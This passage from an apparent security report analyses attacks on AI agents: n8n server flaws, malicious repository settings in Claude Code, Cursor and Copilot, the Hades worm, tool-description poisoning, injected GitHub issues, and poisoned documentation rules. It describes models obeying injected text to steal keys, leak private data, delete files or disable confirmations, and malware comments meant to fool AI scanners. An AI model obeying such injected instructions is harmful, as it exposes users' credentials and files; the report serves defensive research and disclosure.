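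Two files were enough for a takeover. The database held the administrator's account details, and the configuration file held the secret key n8n uses to sign login cookies. Attias used both to forge an administrator's cookie, logged in, and added an Execute Command node to a new workflow. This node runs commands on the server by design, so the last step required no further flaw. GitLab's *GHSA-365g-vjw2-grx8* (2025) had already warned that the node is dangerous unless the company fully trusts every user.

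An attacker who could read the same two files might also be able to decrypt every stored credential without logging in. Attias calls the secret in the configuration file n8n's encryption key, and it appears to be the master key that unlocks the credentials in the database.

### How many servers Ni8mare put at risk

Attias estimated, without explaining how, that the flaw affected 100,000 servers worldwide. Censys, which scans the internet for exposed systems, found 26,512 hosts running a vulnerable version. In *The Ni8mare Test*, King (2026) searched for n8n servers of any version and found more than 70,000 that outsiders could reach. If that search was reasonably complete, Attias's estimate must either be too high or include many servers inside private networks.

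A vulnerable version was not enough for an attack. King, who works for the security testing company Horizon3.ai, identifies two further requirements:

- The server must have a form that anyone can open without logging in.
- The attacker must have some way to retrieve the copied file, such as an assistant that can read it.

King found n8n's chat component on only 76 of the 70,000 servers, and found no Horizon3.ai customer with an exploitable configuration. More than 76 servers may be at risk, because a chat assistant is only one way to get a file out, and n8n describes another in its own notice. Horizon3.ai's customers may also be better protected than most companies, because they pay for security testing.

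In its notice, n8n (2026) describes the danger as limited to workflows that begin with a form and end with a page that returns a file to the visitor. It calls the attack theoretical and possible only "under specific limited conditions". Attias's demonstration did not fit this description, because the file came out through the chat assistant, not a form's final page. Someone who relied on the notice to decide whether to update might have overlooked a workflow like the one Attias attacked.

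n8n fixed the flaw quickly but announced it late. Attias reported it on 9 November 2025, and n8n released the fix in version 1.121.0 on 18 November. Versions from 1.65 to 1.120.4 were vulnerable. n8n did not tell users about the flaw until January, and explained that it had wanted to let customers update first and avoid setting off widespread attacks. For 50 days, companies running their own servers had no public warning that this update was urgent.

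Cyera published its analysis on 7 January 2026. According to Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026), an independent researcher released working attack code the same day. That left companies that had not yet updated almost no time to do so.

Baines reports in *n8n Should Have More Than One CISA KEV Entry* that attackers tried to exploit Ni8mare on decoy servers run by VulnCheck, a company that tracks the exploitation of known flaws. Two other monitoring organisations, Shadowserver and GreyNoise, reported daily attempts. VulnCheck added Ni8mare to its own list of exploited flaws on 9 January, two days after the flaw was published.

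These reports show that attackers were looking for vulnerable servers, but not that they found any with a suitable workflow. King had warned on 8 January that many outlets count any attempt, successful or not, as active exploitation. None of these sources names a company that lost data through Ni8mare.

### CVE-2025-68613 and the CISA listing

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. On 11 March 2026 it added its first n8n flaw, CVE-2025-68613, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. This flaw is separate from Ni8mare, and n8n had patched it in December. US federal agencies had until 25 March to deal with it.

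This flaw was in n8n's expressions, short formulas that users write to calculate values in a workflow. NIST's *CVE-2025-68613*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, explains that n8n didn't isolate these formulas well enough from the rest of the server, so a logged-in user could write one that ran code with n8n's own privileges. The attacker could then read sensitive data and alter workflows. If the assistant was built in n8n, the attacker could change its standing instructions or replace its tools.

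The flaw affected versions from 0.211.0 onwards, and n8n fixed it in 1.120.4, 1.121.1 and 1.122.0. Rapid7's article gives the first fixed version as 1.20.4, apparently by mistake. A company running version 1.110 that relied on that number would have concluded it was safe. Baines found that many exposed servers were still running versions from around 1.110 in March.

NIST's entry also suggests that companies unable to update immediately allow only trusted people to edit workflows and restrict what n8n can do on the machine and the network. These temporary measures do not remove the risk entirely.

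CISA's catalogue entry does not describe the attacks behind the listing. *Zerobot Malware Targets n8n Automation Platform* (Lefton, 2026) describes the best-documented ones. Lefton works for Akamai, which runs decoy servers around the world. From mid-January, Zerobot, malware that builds a network of hijacked machines, tried to install itself on these decoys through n8n. Such malware usually targets routers and security cameras. Losing control of an n8n server is more serious for a company because the server connects to so many internal systems.

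However, the attempts may not have used this flaw. The request that Lefton reproduces would run a workflow containing an Execute Command node, which is designed to run commands. The request contains no expression. n8n should refuse such a request unless the attacker has a valid login. An attacker with a login would not need CVE-2025-68613, and the December patch would not stop the command.

Lefton calls these the first reported attacks on the flaw, but *About the Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* mentions an earlier report, in which the security company Resecurity described signs of exploitation on 26 December. Attack code had been available on GitHub since 22 December. GCVE, another vulnerability database, lists ransomware groups' use of the flaw as unknown in its entry *CVE-2025-68613*.

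Baines argues that attackers were probably combining CVE-2025-68613 with Ni8mare. CVE-2025-68613 requires a login, which an attacker scanning thousands of servers is unlikely to have but can get through Ni8mare. Public attack code combines the two. Baines therefore thinks that CISA should also list Ni8mare, and that companies are wrong to treat the listed flaw as less urgent because it requires a login.

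The combination is possible, but we can't tell from the argument how often it happened. Ni8mare itself needs an open form and a way to retrieve files, which an attacker scanning at random is also unlikely to find. Many of the attempts may have failed. VulnCheck sells access to its exploitation data, so it has an interest in showing that CISA's free catalogue is incomplete.

Baines also cites reports linking the flaw to MuddyWater, a hacking group that works for the Iranian state. VPN Central's *MuddyWater-style campaign scanned 12,000 systems before hitting Middle East critical sectors* lists CVE-2025-68613 among at least five flaws that the attackers used to gain access. The attackers stole files from some of their victims, but they also guessed passwords for Outlook email accounts, and the list of flaws does not show whether any victim's data left through n8n. VPN Central dates the start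 of the campaign to February 2025, ten months before the n8n flaw became public, so either the attackers began using the flaw later or the date is wrong.

By mid-March, many companies had still not updated. On 16 March, Intel 471 counted 71,537 n8n servers of all versions on the open internet. VulnCheck's scan found over 14,000 servers in 96 countries still vulnerable to CVE-2025-68613. If the two counts are comparable, about one in five exposed servers lacked a patch that was then three months old.

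### Why one update was not enough

n8n's patch for CVE-2025-68613 did not fully close the hole. Baines reports that another researcher, Fatih Celik, found several ways around it, which n8n then addressed as a separate flaw, CVE-2026-25049. Companies that had installed the December patch had to update again.

Researchers kept finding similar weaknesses in n8n. It lets users write formulas and code inside a workflow, and it has to run them without giving them access to the whole server. Several of the flaws below are failures to isolate this code. The details come from Rapid7, NIST and AhnLab's *N8n Security Update Advisory*.

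| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Login needed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-21858 (Ni8mare) | Read files through a web form | No | 1.121.0 |
| CVE-2025-68613 | Run code through an expression | Yes | 1.120.4, 1.121.1, 1.122.0 |
| CVE-2026-21877 | Write files and run code | Yes | 1.121.3 |
| CVE-2025-68668 (N8scape) | Escape the isolation around Python code | Yes | 2.0.0 |
| CVE-2025-68697 | Read and write files through an older way of running JavaScript | Yes | 2.0.0 |
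| CVE-2026-0863 | Escape n8n's Python task runner | Yes | 2.3.5, 2.4.2, and 1.x versions after 1.123.14 |
| CVE-2026-1470 | Run code through an expression | Yes | 1.123.17, 2.4.5, 2.5.1 |

The flaws that require a login matter most in companies where many people can edit workflows. An attacker who becomes administrator through Ni8mare can often run commands without these flaws, as Attias did with the Execute Command node. If the company has disabled that node, the flaws become useful to the attacker.

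The overlapping versions made it easy to stop updating too soon. A company on 1.120.4 had the patch for CVE-2025-68613 but was still open to Ni8mare. Version 1.121.0, which n8n and Cyera both recommended as the minimum in January, fixed Ni8mare but was vulnerable to CVE-2025-68613. In its January notice, n8n correctly told version 2 users that they didn't need to do anything about Ni8mare, but anyone who stayed on 2.0.0 was exposed to the last two flaws in the table.

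## Configuration files in code repositories: Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot

Opening a folder can be enough to trigger an attack through a coding assistant, whereas a malicious n8n plugin does nothing until someone installs it and runs a workflow. Coding assistants help programmers write and repair software inside a repository, the folder that holds a project's files and their history. Programmers often clone, or copy, repositories that strangers have published on GitHub. Some files in a repository configure the assistant, so whoever wrote them has some control over the assistant of anyone who opens the project.

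In 2025 and 2026, researchers found flaws of this kind in Anthropic's command-line assistant Claude Code, in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and in GitHub Copilot, which runs in Microsoft's editor VS Code. *Takedown*, a 2025 academic study, identifies 15 security issues across eight coding assistants. By combining these issues, the researchers ran code of their choice through five of the assistants and stole data through four. By June 2026, attackers were planting malicious configuration files in real repositories.

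### Settings files and instruction files

A settings file holds values that the assistant's ordinary software applies directly, without involving the model. It might contain a command to run at start-up, a list of MCP servers to launch, or the network address to which the assistant sends its requests. An attack through a settings file therefore works through that software and doesn't need to manipulate the model.

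An instruction file contains written guidance, such as a request to run the tests after every change. The software adds this text to the model's context, so an attack works only if the model follows the malicious instructions. The same is true of attacks through Docker image labels.

Teams keep both kinds of file in the repository so that everyone's assistant behaves the same way. Claude Code reads a project's settings from `.claude/settings.json` and its list of MCP servers from `.mcp.json`. Anthropic says in its documentation that engineers check the list of allowed servers into source control and that Anthropic does not audit the servers.

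An attacker can get a harmful settings file to a programmer by publishing a useful-looking project as bait, submitting a pull request (a proposed change to someone else's project) or using a colleague's hijacked account (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026, *Caught in the Hook*). Donenfeld and Vanunu add that programmers see these files as metadata and rarely review them as carefully as code.

The main protection is a trust dialog, where the user says whether they trust a folder before the assistant starts work there. The danger of a setting depends partly on whether it takes effect before or after the user answers.

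### Claude Code: a start-up command after the trust dialog

Donenfeld and Vanunu of the security company Check Point found three flaws in how Claude Code handled project settings. The earliest involved hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, for example to tidy the code after each edit. Anyone who could change the project's settings file could add a hook.

Researchers wrote a hook that opened the calculator when Claude Code started. The trust dialog mentioned executing files "with your permission", and Claude Code normally asked before each command, so they expected another question. When they accepted the dialog, the calculator opened immediately. They then used a hook to take remote control of the machine.

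The hook ran only after the user trusted the folder, but the dialog did not explain what that meant. Anthropic's advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), treats the unclear warning as the vulnerability and has a severity score of 8.8. Anthropic reworded the dialog in version 1.0.87, but hooks still ran without a separate confirmation once the user accepted it.

### Claude Code: settings that acted before the user answered

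The new wording explicitly warned that commands in `.mcp.json` might run. Donenfeld and Vanunu therefore looked for a way to run a command without the user's agreement, and found two settings that automatically approve a project's MCP servers, either all of them or only those listed by name. Both settings could be in the repository's own settings file, so whoever supplied a server could also approve it.

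Claude Code starts a local MCP server by running a command. With automatic approval on, it ran the researchers' command, which opened a calculator, before they could read the trust dialog. NIST's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025) confirms that code could run before the user accepted the dialog. Since version 1.0.111, Claude Code has waited for the user's approval before starting these servers, whatever the repository's settings.

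The remaining flaw exposed the user's API key, which Claude Code sends to Anthropic with every request so that Anthropic can identify and bill the customer. A project setting, `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, could redirect those requests to another address. Donenfeld and Vanunu routed the traffic through their own machine and saw Claude Code send several requests, each containing the full key in plain text, before they had answered the dialog.

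An attacker with the key could run up the victim's bill and reach colleagues' files, because every key in a shared Anthropic workspace has access to the files the team stores there. The service did not let users download uploaded files directly, so the researchers used a key to have Claude generate an identical copy, which they could download. They could also delete files or add new ones.

| Project setting | What it could do | When it acted | Identifier and score | Anthropic's fix, according to Donenfeld and Vanunu |
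|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hook | Run a command | After the user trusted the folder | GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6, 8.8 | A clearer warning |
| Automatic approval of MCP servers | Run a command | Before | CVE-2025-59536, 8.7 | Servers wait for approval |
| Network address | Send the API key to an attacker | Before | CVE-2026-21852, 5.3 | Requests wait for approval |

All three settings worked as code, so an attacker did not need to persuade the model. The medium score for the stolen key is reasonable for a programmer working alone, but it probably understates the harm to a team with confidential files in its workspace.

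Accounts of the last fix differ. Donenfeld and Vanunu write that Claude Code now sends no requests until the user accepts the dialog. Adversa AI, another security company, states in *TrustFall* that Anthropic stopped projects from changing the address. If the fix only delays requests, a user who trusts a malicious folder could still expose the key. NIST's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* (2026) lists version 2.0.65 as the fixed version but does not establish which account is correct.

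Donenfeld and Vanunu published their findings on 25 February 2026, after Anthropic had fixed all three flaws, and they report no victims. Claude Code updates itself by default, so most users would have received the fixes.

### More ways around the dialog

Other researchers found more code that ran before the user had answered the dialog. When it started, Claude Code used Git, the program that records a project's history, to gather information about the folder. Some Git settings name a program for Git to run, and Nizry, in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, describes how an attacker could use one of these settings to run code. Anthropic removed the Git command responsible in version 2.0.34, but Nizry found five other Git commands that version 2.0.50 still ran before the dialog, and exploited one of them.

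Git does not copy this settings file when someone clones a repository, so the attacker would have to deliver the folder another way, such as in a zip archive. Nizry also found two settings in `.claude/settings.json` that ran commands too early, and cloning does copy that file. Anthropic had fixed all of this by 16 December 2025, in version 2.0.71.

Three more advisories describe similar mistakes:

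- Claude Code checked which version of Yarn, a tool for installing JavaScript packages, was present. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) explains that this check could make Yarn run code from the repository.
- Claude Code read the repository's settings before deciding whether to show the dialog. According to OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026), a repository could use this to skip the question and put the assistant into a more permissive mode.
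- A repository could pose as a folder the user already trusted, and its hooks then ran immediately. Corgea's *Claude Code* notes that the attacker had to know or guess the location of a trusted folder.

Adversa AI argues that Anthropic has patched individual settings without auditing the general practice of accepting them from a project. An outside company can't easily know what Anthropic has reviewed internally. But the fixes show how hard it is to inspect a folder safely before asking the user whether to trust it, since even a version check can run a stranger's code.

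### Cursor: an approved server with a new command

Cursor asked for approval before it first launched a project's MCP server, but Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found in *CVE-2025-54136* that it tied this approval only to the server's name. An attacker who could change a shared repository could add a server with a harmless command, wait for a victim to approve it, and replace the command later. Cursor then ran the new command every time the victim opened the project, without asking again.

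This attack also ran as code. Reading the original command carefully would not have protected a user, because the attacker changed it after the approval. Plugin marketplaces can have the same weakness if someone replaces a plugin after its review.

Cursor released a fix in version 1.3 on 29 July 2025, 13 days after the report. Charikov and colleagues tested the fix and found that any change to a server's entry, even an added space, now triggers a new approval request. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) gives the flaw a score of 7.2. Because an attacker needs write access to the repository, the flaw is more useful against the attacker's own colleagues, or the colleagues of someone whose account the attacker has stolen, than against strangers.

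### Text that leads the model to rewrite settings

An attacker who cannot edit the settings file may be able to get the assistant to edit it. CVE-2025-54135 in Cursor and CVE-2025-53773 in Copilot both allowed attackers to use injected text to run code on the user's machine.

*When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes the Cursor attack, which needed no malicious repository. The user had connected Cursor to Slack, a workplace chat service, through an MCP server. The attacker posted a message in a public channel, and Cursor fetched it. The message led the model to add a new MCP server to Cursor's settings, and Cursor launched that server immediately.

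Abu writes that Cursor saved the model's proposed edit before the user could accept or reject it. According to the narrower official description in GCVE (2025), Cursor required approval to change an existing settings file of this kind but not to create a new one, so the attack would have worked only where the file did not yet exist. Abu places the fix in version 1.3 and GCVE places it in 1.3.9, so a cautious user would rely on the later version.

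In Copilot, the attacker's text switched off the confirmation step. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a post on a security research blog, explains that Copilot could write files in the project without approval. One project setting, still experimental but present in the normal version of VS Code, turned off every confirmation request. The attack took three steps:

1. The user asks Copilot about a source file that contains hidden instructions, and the text enters the context.
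2. The model follows the instructions and adds the setting to the project.
3. Copilot stops asking for confirmation, and the model runs the attacker's command.

Confirmation is also the main protection Docker added to Ask Gordon, but it cannot protect users if the model can turn it off. The same researcher warns that one coding assistant could also rewrite another's settings, because programmers often use several in the same folder.

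The researcher also tried writing instructions in characters that are invisible on screen. These worked several times but were much less reliable, and models often refused to follow them.

The researcher reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in August. Two other researchers found it independently. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* reproduces a social media post from November in which a researcher claims, without giving details, to have bypassed the fix, and reports that Microsoft then patched the bypass as CVE-2025-64660.

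There is no sign that attackers used any of these flaws before the fixes. Tenable says this about both Cursor flaws, and MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* recorded no exploitation of the Copilot flaw when US officials assessed it in August 2025.

### Hades: a worm that plants configuration files

Real attackers adopted the method in June 2026. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) describes Hades, a worm (malware that spreads by itself). Fogel works for Pillar, which also investigated Ask Gordon. Hades steals passwords and keys, including the tokens that let programs change a user's GitHub repositories. It uses a stolen token to find every repository the victim can change and adds configuration files to each. When a colleague opens one of those repositories, the malware can run on their machine and repeat the process.

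The clearest example comes from Miasma, an earlier version of the worm. On 3 June it added the same commit, or recorded set of changes, to five repositories belonging to the programmer Ionut-Cristian Florescu within 49 seconds. The commit touched six files. One was the malware, and the other five existed only to start it:

| File | Tool | How it started the malware | Code or persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
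| `.claude/settings.json` | Claude Code | A hook ran when a session began | Code |
| `.gemini/settings.json` | Gemini, Google's assistant | A hook ran when a session began | Code |
| `.vscode/tasks.json` | VS Code | A task ran when the folder opened | Code |
| `.cursor/rules/setup.mdc` | Cursor | A rule instructed the model to run it | Persuasion |
| `package.json` | npm | A script ran when the programmer tested the project | Code |

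The rule for Cursor presented the malware as a step in setting up the project, so Cursor users were safe if the model declined to run it. The hooks for Claude Code and Gemini did not depend on the model's decision. Hades looks for the files of 14 assistants and related systems in all.

Fogel writes that several of the files act "with no prompt". This leaves out Claude Code's trust dialog. VS Code also blocks such tasks in untrusted folders, as Fogel acknowledges. The claim holds for folders the user has already trusted, and the worm spreads through those repositories. A programmer who trusted a team's project last year has no reason to expect a new trust prompt after downloading a colleague's latest changes. Even when the prompt appears, many people accept internal projects by reflex.

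The number of victims is uncertain. Fogel writes that the worm "reached 73 Microsoft repositories", but according to the article's timeline, GitHub disabled 73 repositories after a malicious commit to one of them. GitHub may have disabled some as a precaution. Fogel also found about 88 encrypted collections of stolen credentials in two hijacked GitHub accounts. These are evidence of theft, but they don't show how many victims were infected by opening a repository and how many by installing one of the infected packages that also spread the worm.

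Pillar read the malware's code but did not run it. Pillar's account of the credential theft relies on the security company StepSecurity and on Florescu, who analysed the copy in his own repository. Beyond the cases already public, Fogel has no evidence that any particular organisation was breached through the configuration files.

Hades also contains text aimed at AI scanners that check code for malware. One comment is meant to persuade the scanner's model that the file is clean. Another contains material that a safety-trained model is likely to refuse to discuss, so that the scan stops before it reaches the malware.

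If the stolen GitHub token stops working, part of the malware deletes the user's home folder. Fogel therefore advises victims to disconnect the machine from the network and remove the malware's background programs before revoking the token.

### What a user accepts by trusting a folder

After the fixes, Claude Code could still start a stranger's MCP server once the user had trusted the folder. Adversa AI reported this to Anthropic, which declined to classify it as a vulnerability. Adversa AI says Anthropic treats "Yes, I trust this folder" as consent to the project's entire configuration. Other vendors have taken similar positions. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* reproduces replies to a separate report on MCP, in which Cursor calls the behaviour "By design" because the user has to accept the change.

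This view is defensible because a programmer who opens a project usually intends to build or test it, which runs the author's code anyway. Shared settings also save each team member from setting up the same tools by hand.

Adversa AI objects that users can't see what they are agreeing to, though it does not dispute that trust should have this effect. Before version 2.1, Claude Code's dialog warned that `.mcp.json` could execute code and let the user trust the folder with MCP servers switched off. The newer dialog asks whether this is "a project you created or one you trust" and does not mention the servers. It says Claude Code will be able to execute files "here", but an MCP server can open any file the user can, anywhere on the machine, unless a sandbox confines it.

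Adversa AI found that three other command-line assistants also started a project's servers as soon as the user trusted the folder. In all four, the default answer was yes.

| Assistant | Does the dialog mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |

Anthropic's decisions support Adversa AI's argument. In 2025 the company accepted that an unclear warning about hooks was a vulnerability. Anthropic also shows a separate red warning, with "No, exit" preselected, when a project tries to turn off confirmation for the model's tools. It shows no such warning when a project approves its own MCP servers, although those servers start before the model has done anything.

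A better dialog might not help much. SecurityWeek compares the question to Chrome's security warnings, which almost everyone clicks through. Listing the server names also helps little if the attacker has called a malicious server "linter", the usual name for a tool that checks code for mistakes. Adversa AI therefore also recommends that Claude Code ignore any approval that comes from the project itself.

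Administrators can already impose this rule through central settings that a repository can't override. Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's chief technology officer, said in Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* that the company has rarely seen customers do so.

The argument from consent does not apply to servers that automatically test proposed changes, where Claude Code shows no trust dialog because no user is present to answer it. Adversa AI demonstrated on its own test repository that a malicious `.mcp.json` could send out the server's environment variables, including a secret planted for the test. On a public project, a stranger could supply such a file in a pull request. Adversa AI advises against running Claude Code this way on any server that handles pull requests from untrusted contributors.

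## Tool servers: false tool descriptions and poisoned tool results

Once a user trusts a folder, Claude Code and several similar assistants start the MCP servers listed in it. These servers, like those a user installs deliberately, can mislead the assistant through their tool descriptions, which enter the model's context before it calls any tool, or through the results they return after each call. A server's maker can also release an update that behaves differently from the version the user approved.

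A legitimate tool server can still pass on malicious text written by a stranger, as GitHub's official server did in a 2025 demonstration. Checking who made a server offers some protection against malicious servers but none against this kind of attack.

### An adding tool that asked for private keys

An MCP server lists each of its tools with a name, a plain-language description and the inputs it accepts. The model receives the full list, but users typically see a shortened version.

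Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), published on 1 April, introduced the term "tool poisoning" for hiding malicious instructions in such a description. Invariant, which develops security tools for AI systems, built a server whose only tool added two numbers, and connected it to Cursor:

1. The tool accepted two numbers and an extra piece of text called a side note.
2. Its description told the model to read two files and copy them into the side note, or the tool would not work. One file held Cursor's MCP settings, which often include passwords for other services. The other was a private key for logging in to remote machines.
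3. When the user asked for a sum, the model read the files and called the tool with their contents in the side note.
4. The server received the files along with the numbers.

The description also included instructions for the model to talk about the mathematics of addition and not to mention the files. Cursor prompted the user to confirm the call, but even the expanded view of the request hid the stolen key, so a careful user would have seen what looked like a harmless request to add two numbers.

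In a second experiment, the researchers also connected Cursor to a trusted server that could send email. They changed the adding tool's description to say that all email had to go to a particular address for technical reasons. Cursor sent the user's messages to that address even when the user had named a different recipient. Invariant calls this shadowing. The assistant never has to call the malicious tool, so a log of its actions would show only the trusted tool.

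Invariant's screenshots show that both attacks worked, but it does not report how many attempts failed, and it names no victims.

### How often models follow a poisoned description

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, made the first systematic measurement of attacks that use poisoned tool descriptions. They collected 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and wrote 1,348 test cases, each pairing an ordinary user request with a poisoned description. They put the description in the model's context alongside the server's genuine tools and recorded the tool calls the model generated. They counted an attack as successful if the model tried to use a genuine tool to do what the attacker wanted.

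Across 20 model settings, the attack's average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, against OpenAI's o1-mini. Models rarely recognised the attack. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in fewer than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the instruction. In 18.9% of failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. The researchers did not count this as a success because it was less stealthy, but a hostile server could still do harm that way.

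The most effective attacks changed one detail of something the user had requested, such as the recipient of an email, and succeeded 46.7% of the time. Almost none of the injections written for tool results worked when the researchers put them in tool descriptions. The researchers suggest that a description also has to tell the model when to act, because the model receives it before the user has asked for anything.

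Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable. Turning on reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, raised the share of cases in which Qwen3-8B followed the attacker from 14.0% to 41.8%. The evidence that larger models are more vulnerable is weaker. With reasoning on, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 followed the attacker in 58.5% of cases, and the 235-billion-parameter version in 50.6%.

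These models are now old. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), of the software company Dynatrace, tested 18 models on 22–24 July 2026. They ran 45 attack scenarios through 11 frameworks (code libraries for building assistants) and through OpenAI's API without a framework.

Unlike MCPTox, this test let the tools run. The assistant could open a folder containing a planted secret, and it was connected to an honest server and a hostile one. Another server played the attacker's website and recorded every request it received. Some scenarios put the hostile text in tool results or other fields, but most used the description. Overall, 22.9% of attacks succeeded, with large differences between models:

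| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The study's definition of success is broad. The planted secret reached the attacker's website in 255 trials, about 2.8% of the trials with a valid result. In about half of the successful attacks, the model put the attacker's address into a call to one of the hostile server's own tools, but in this test those tools recorded the call and sent nothing on. A real hostile server would have received whatever the model put in the call, so the rate of theft in real attacks could be well above 2.8%.

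The two studies do not show how the risk has changed since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 followed the attacker in 70.9% of valid cases in MCPTox but 3.6% in the newer test, so test design can greatly affect the results. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure whether each model could complete its tasks without an attack, so a model that seldom used tools would have looked resistant. They also built their scenarios from published techniques, which newer models may have encountered in training.

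*Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) adds that even in a fully reproducible test of this kind, the reported outcome can depend partly on how the researchers labelled the trial. This problem does not affect the 255 confirmed thefts, because the record of requests to the attacker's website shows what arrived there.

In the newer test, the gap between the best and worst models is too large to dismiss. Newer models were not always safer, since Mistral Large 3 did about twice as badly as its predecessor. Recognising an attack did not always prevent it either. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the prompt injection but still made the tool call the attacker wanted.

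The frameworks added little protection. None checked descriptions for malicious instructions, and with most of them, attacks succeeded about as often as with OpenAI's API alone. Pydantic AI did better, with an attack success rate of 16.6%, because it does not load two tools with the same name, which stops a malicious tool from posing as a trusted one. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, but only because it rarely completed the outgoing calls that the model requested.

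Shaikh and Montaruli also built a simple scanner that searched descriptions for suspicious wording. It caught 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, six of them because they mentioned another tool by name. An attacker could make scanning harder by spreading malicious instructions across several descriptions. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* reports that an attack called ShareLock does this.

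### GitHub: private data in a public pull request

A tool's result can mislead the model even if the tool's description is accurate. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) demonstrated this with GitHub's official MCP server, which lets an assistant read and change a user's repositories.

The researchers set up a GitHub account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private ones. Anyone can open an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers opened one in which they complained that the game's author deserved more recognition, and asked the reader to look through all the author's repositories and add information about the author to the project.

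Invariant then asked Claude 4 Opus, a very recent model at the time, to look at the project's open issues. The assistant fetched the issue, read the private repositories and put what it found in a pull request on the public repository. Anyone could read the names of the user's private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. The user was fictitious, and Invariant reports no real victims.

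GitHub's server worked as intended throughout. It returned the issue the assistant requested and created the pull request the assistant specified. Willison points out in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that this one server provided all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

Claude Desktop, the program in the demonstration, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* notes that a developer who checked every action could avoid the attack, but the researchers suspect that many choose "always allow". Invariant demonstrated the theft with only one model, though it claims that the attack affects any assistant using the server, whatever its model. The server does expose all these assistants to hostile issues, but the 2026 measurements suggest that models differ greatly in how often they would comply.

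Invariant argues that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing the server. It recommends limiting an assistant to one repository per session, which would have stopped this theft, and it offers a product that can enforce the rule.

GitHub did make changes that reduce the risk. In August, GitHub (2025) began scanning tool calls involving public repositories for exposed secrets such as passwords and keys. The scan would probably not have caught a salary or a plan to move abroad. According to GitHub (2025), a later option called lockdown mode withholds from the model any text written by people who lack permission to change the repository. This would have blocked the stranger's issue, but it would also block genuine bug reports from the public, which developers often want the assistant to read.

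Lockdown mode was later found to have a flaw. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* (2026), when several people shared one copy of the server over the web, it checked everyone's repositories with the first user's login. Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* explains that these checks could give the wrong answer for other users and let an outsider's text through to the model. The flaw affected versions 0.22.0 to 1.1.1 and has a medium severity score of 6.0.

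### ContextCrush: instructions delivered with documentation

Context7 is an MCP server that gives coding assistants up-to-date documentation for software libraries, the ready-made code that programmers build on. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that Context7 has more than 8 million downloads on npm. Upstash, which runs Context7, let each library's maintainers add "Custom Rules", instructions to help assistants interpret the documentation.

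Noma, which also discovered DockerDash, found that Context7 passed these rules to assistants exactly as the maintainers had written them. An attacker could use a GitHub account to register a library, write malicious rules and wait for a programmer to ask an assistant about the library. In Noma's test, the rules led the assistant to search for files of passwords and keys, send their contents to a repository the attacker controlled, and delete files from the programmer's machine, supposedly to clean up.

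Like GitHub's server, Context7 was not malicious, but its problem was harder to fix. A GitHub issue is information for the assistant to report, whereas a custom rule is supposed to influence what the assistant does. Removing every instruction from the rules would make the feature useless, so a filter has to separate helpful instructions from harmful ones.

Noma told Upstash about the flaw on 18 February 2026. Five days later Upstash released a fix that cleans up the rules and adds other safeguards. The attack could have reached users of Cursor, Claude Code and the code editor Windsurf, but Infosecurity Magazine says there is no evidence that anyone used it outside Noma's test.

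The magazine calls the flaw critical, while NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026) lists a medium score of 6.4, assigned by VulnCheck. The score's breakdown records no harm to Context7 but serious harm to the systems connected to it. This probably helps explain the lower score, though the flaw can still lead an assistant to delete a programmer's files.

### postmark-mcp: fifteen working versions, then a hidden copy

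Postmark is a service that companies use to send emails such as invoices and password reset links. In September 2025 researchers found that an MCP server for it, published on npm as `postmark-mcp`, was secretly copying users' emails to its publisher. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* reports that the publisher had copied a legitimate project's code and added a single line. Postmark maintained the original on GitHub under the same name, according to ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the npm package and that its own services remained secure.

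Koi Security, which discovered the theft, found that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked properly, so a review of any of them would have found nothing wrong. Version 1.0.16, which ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates to 17 September, added the extra line, which blind-copied every email the server sent.

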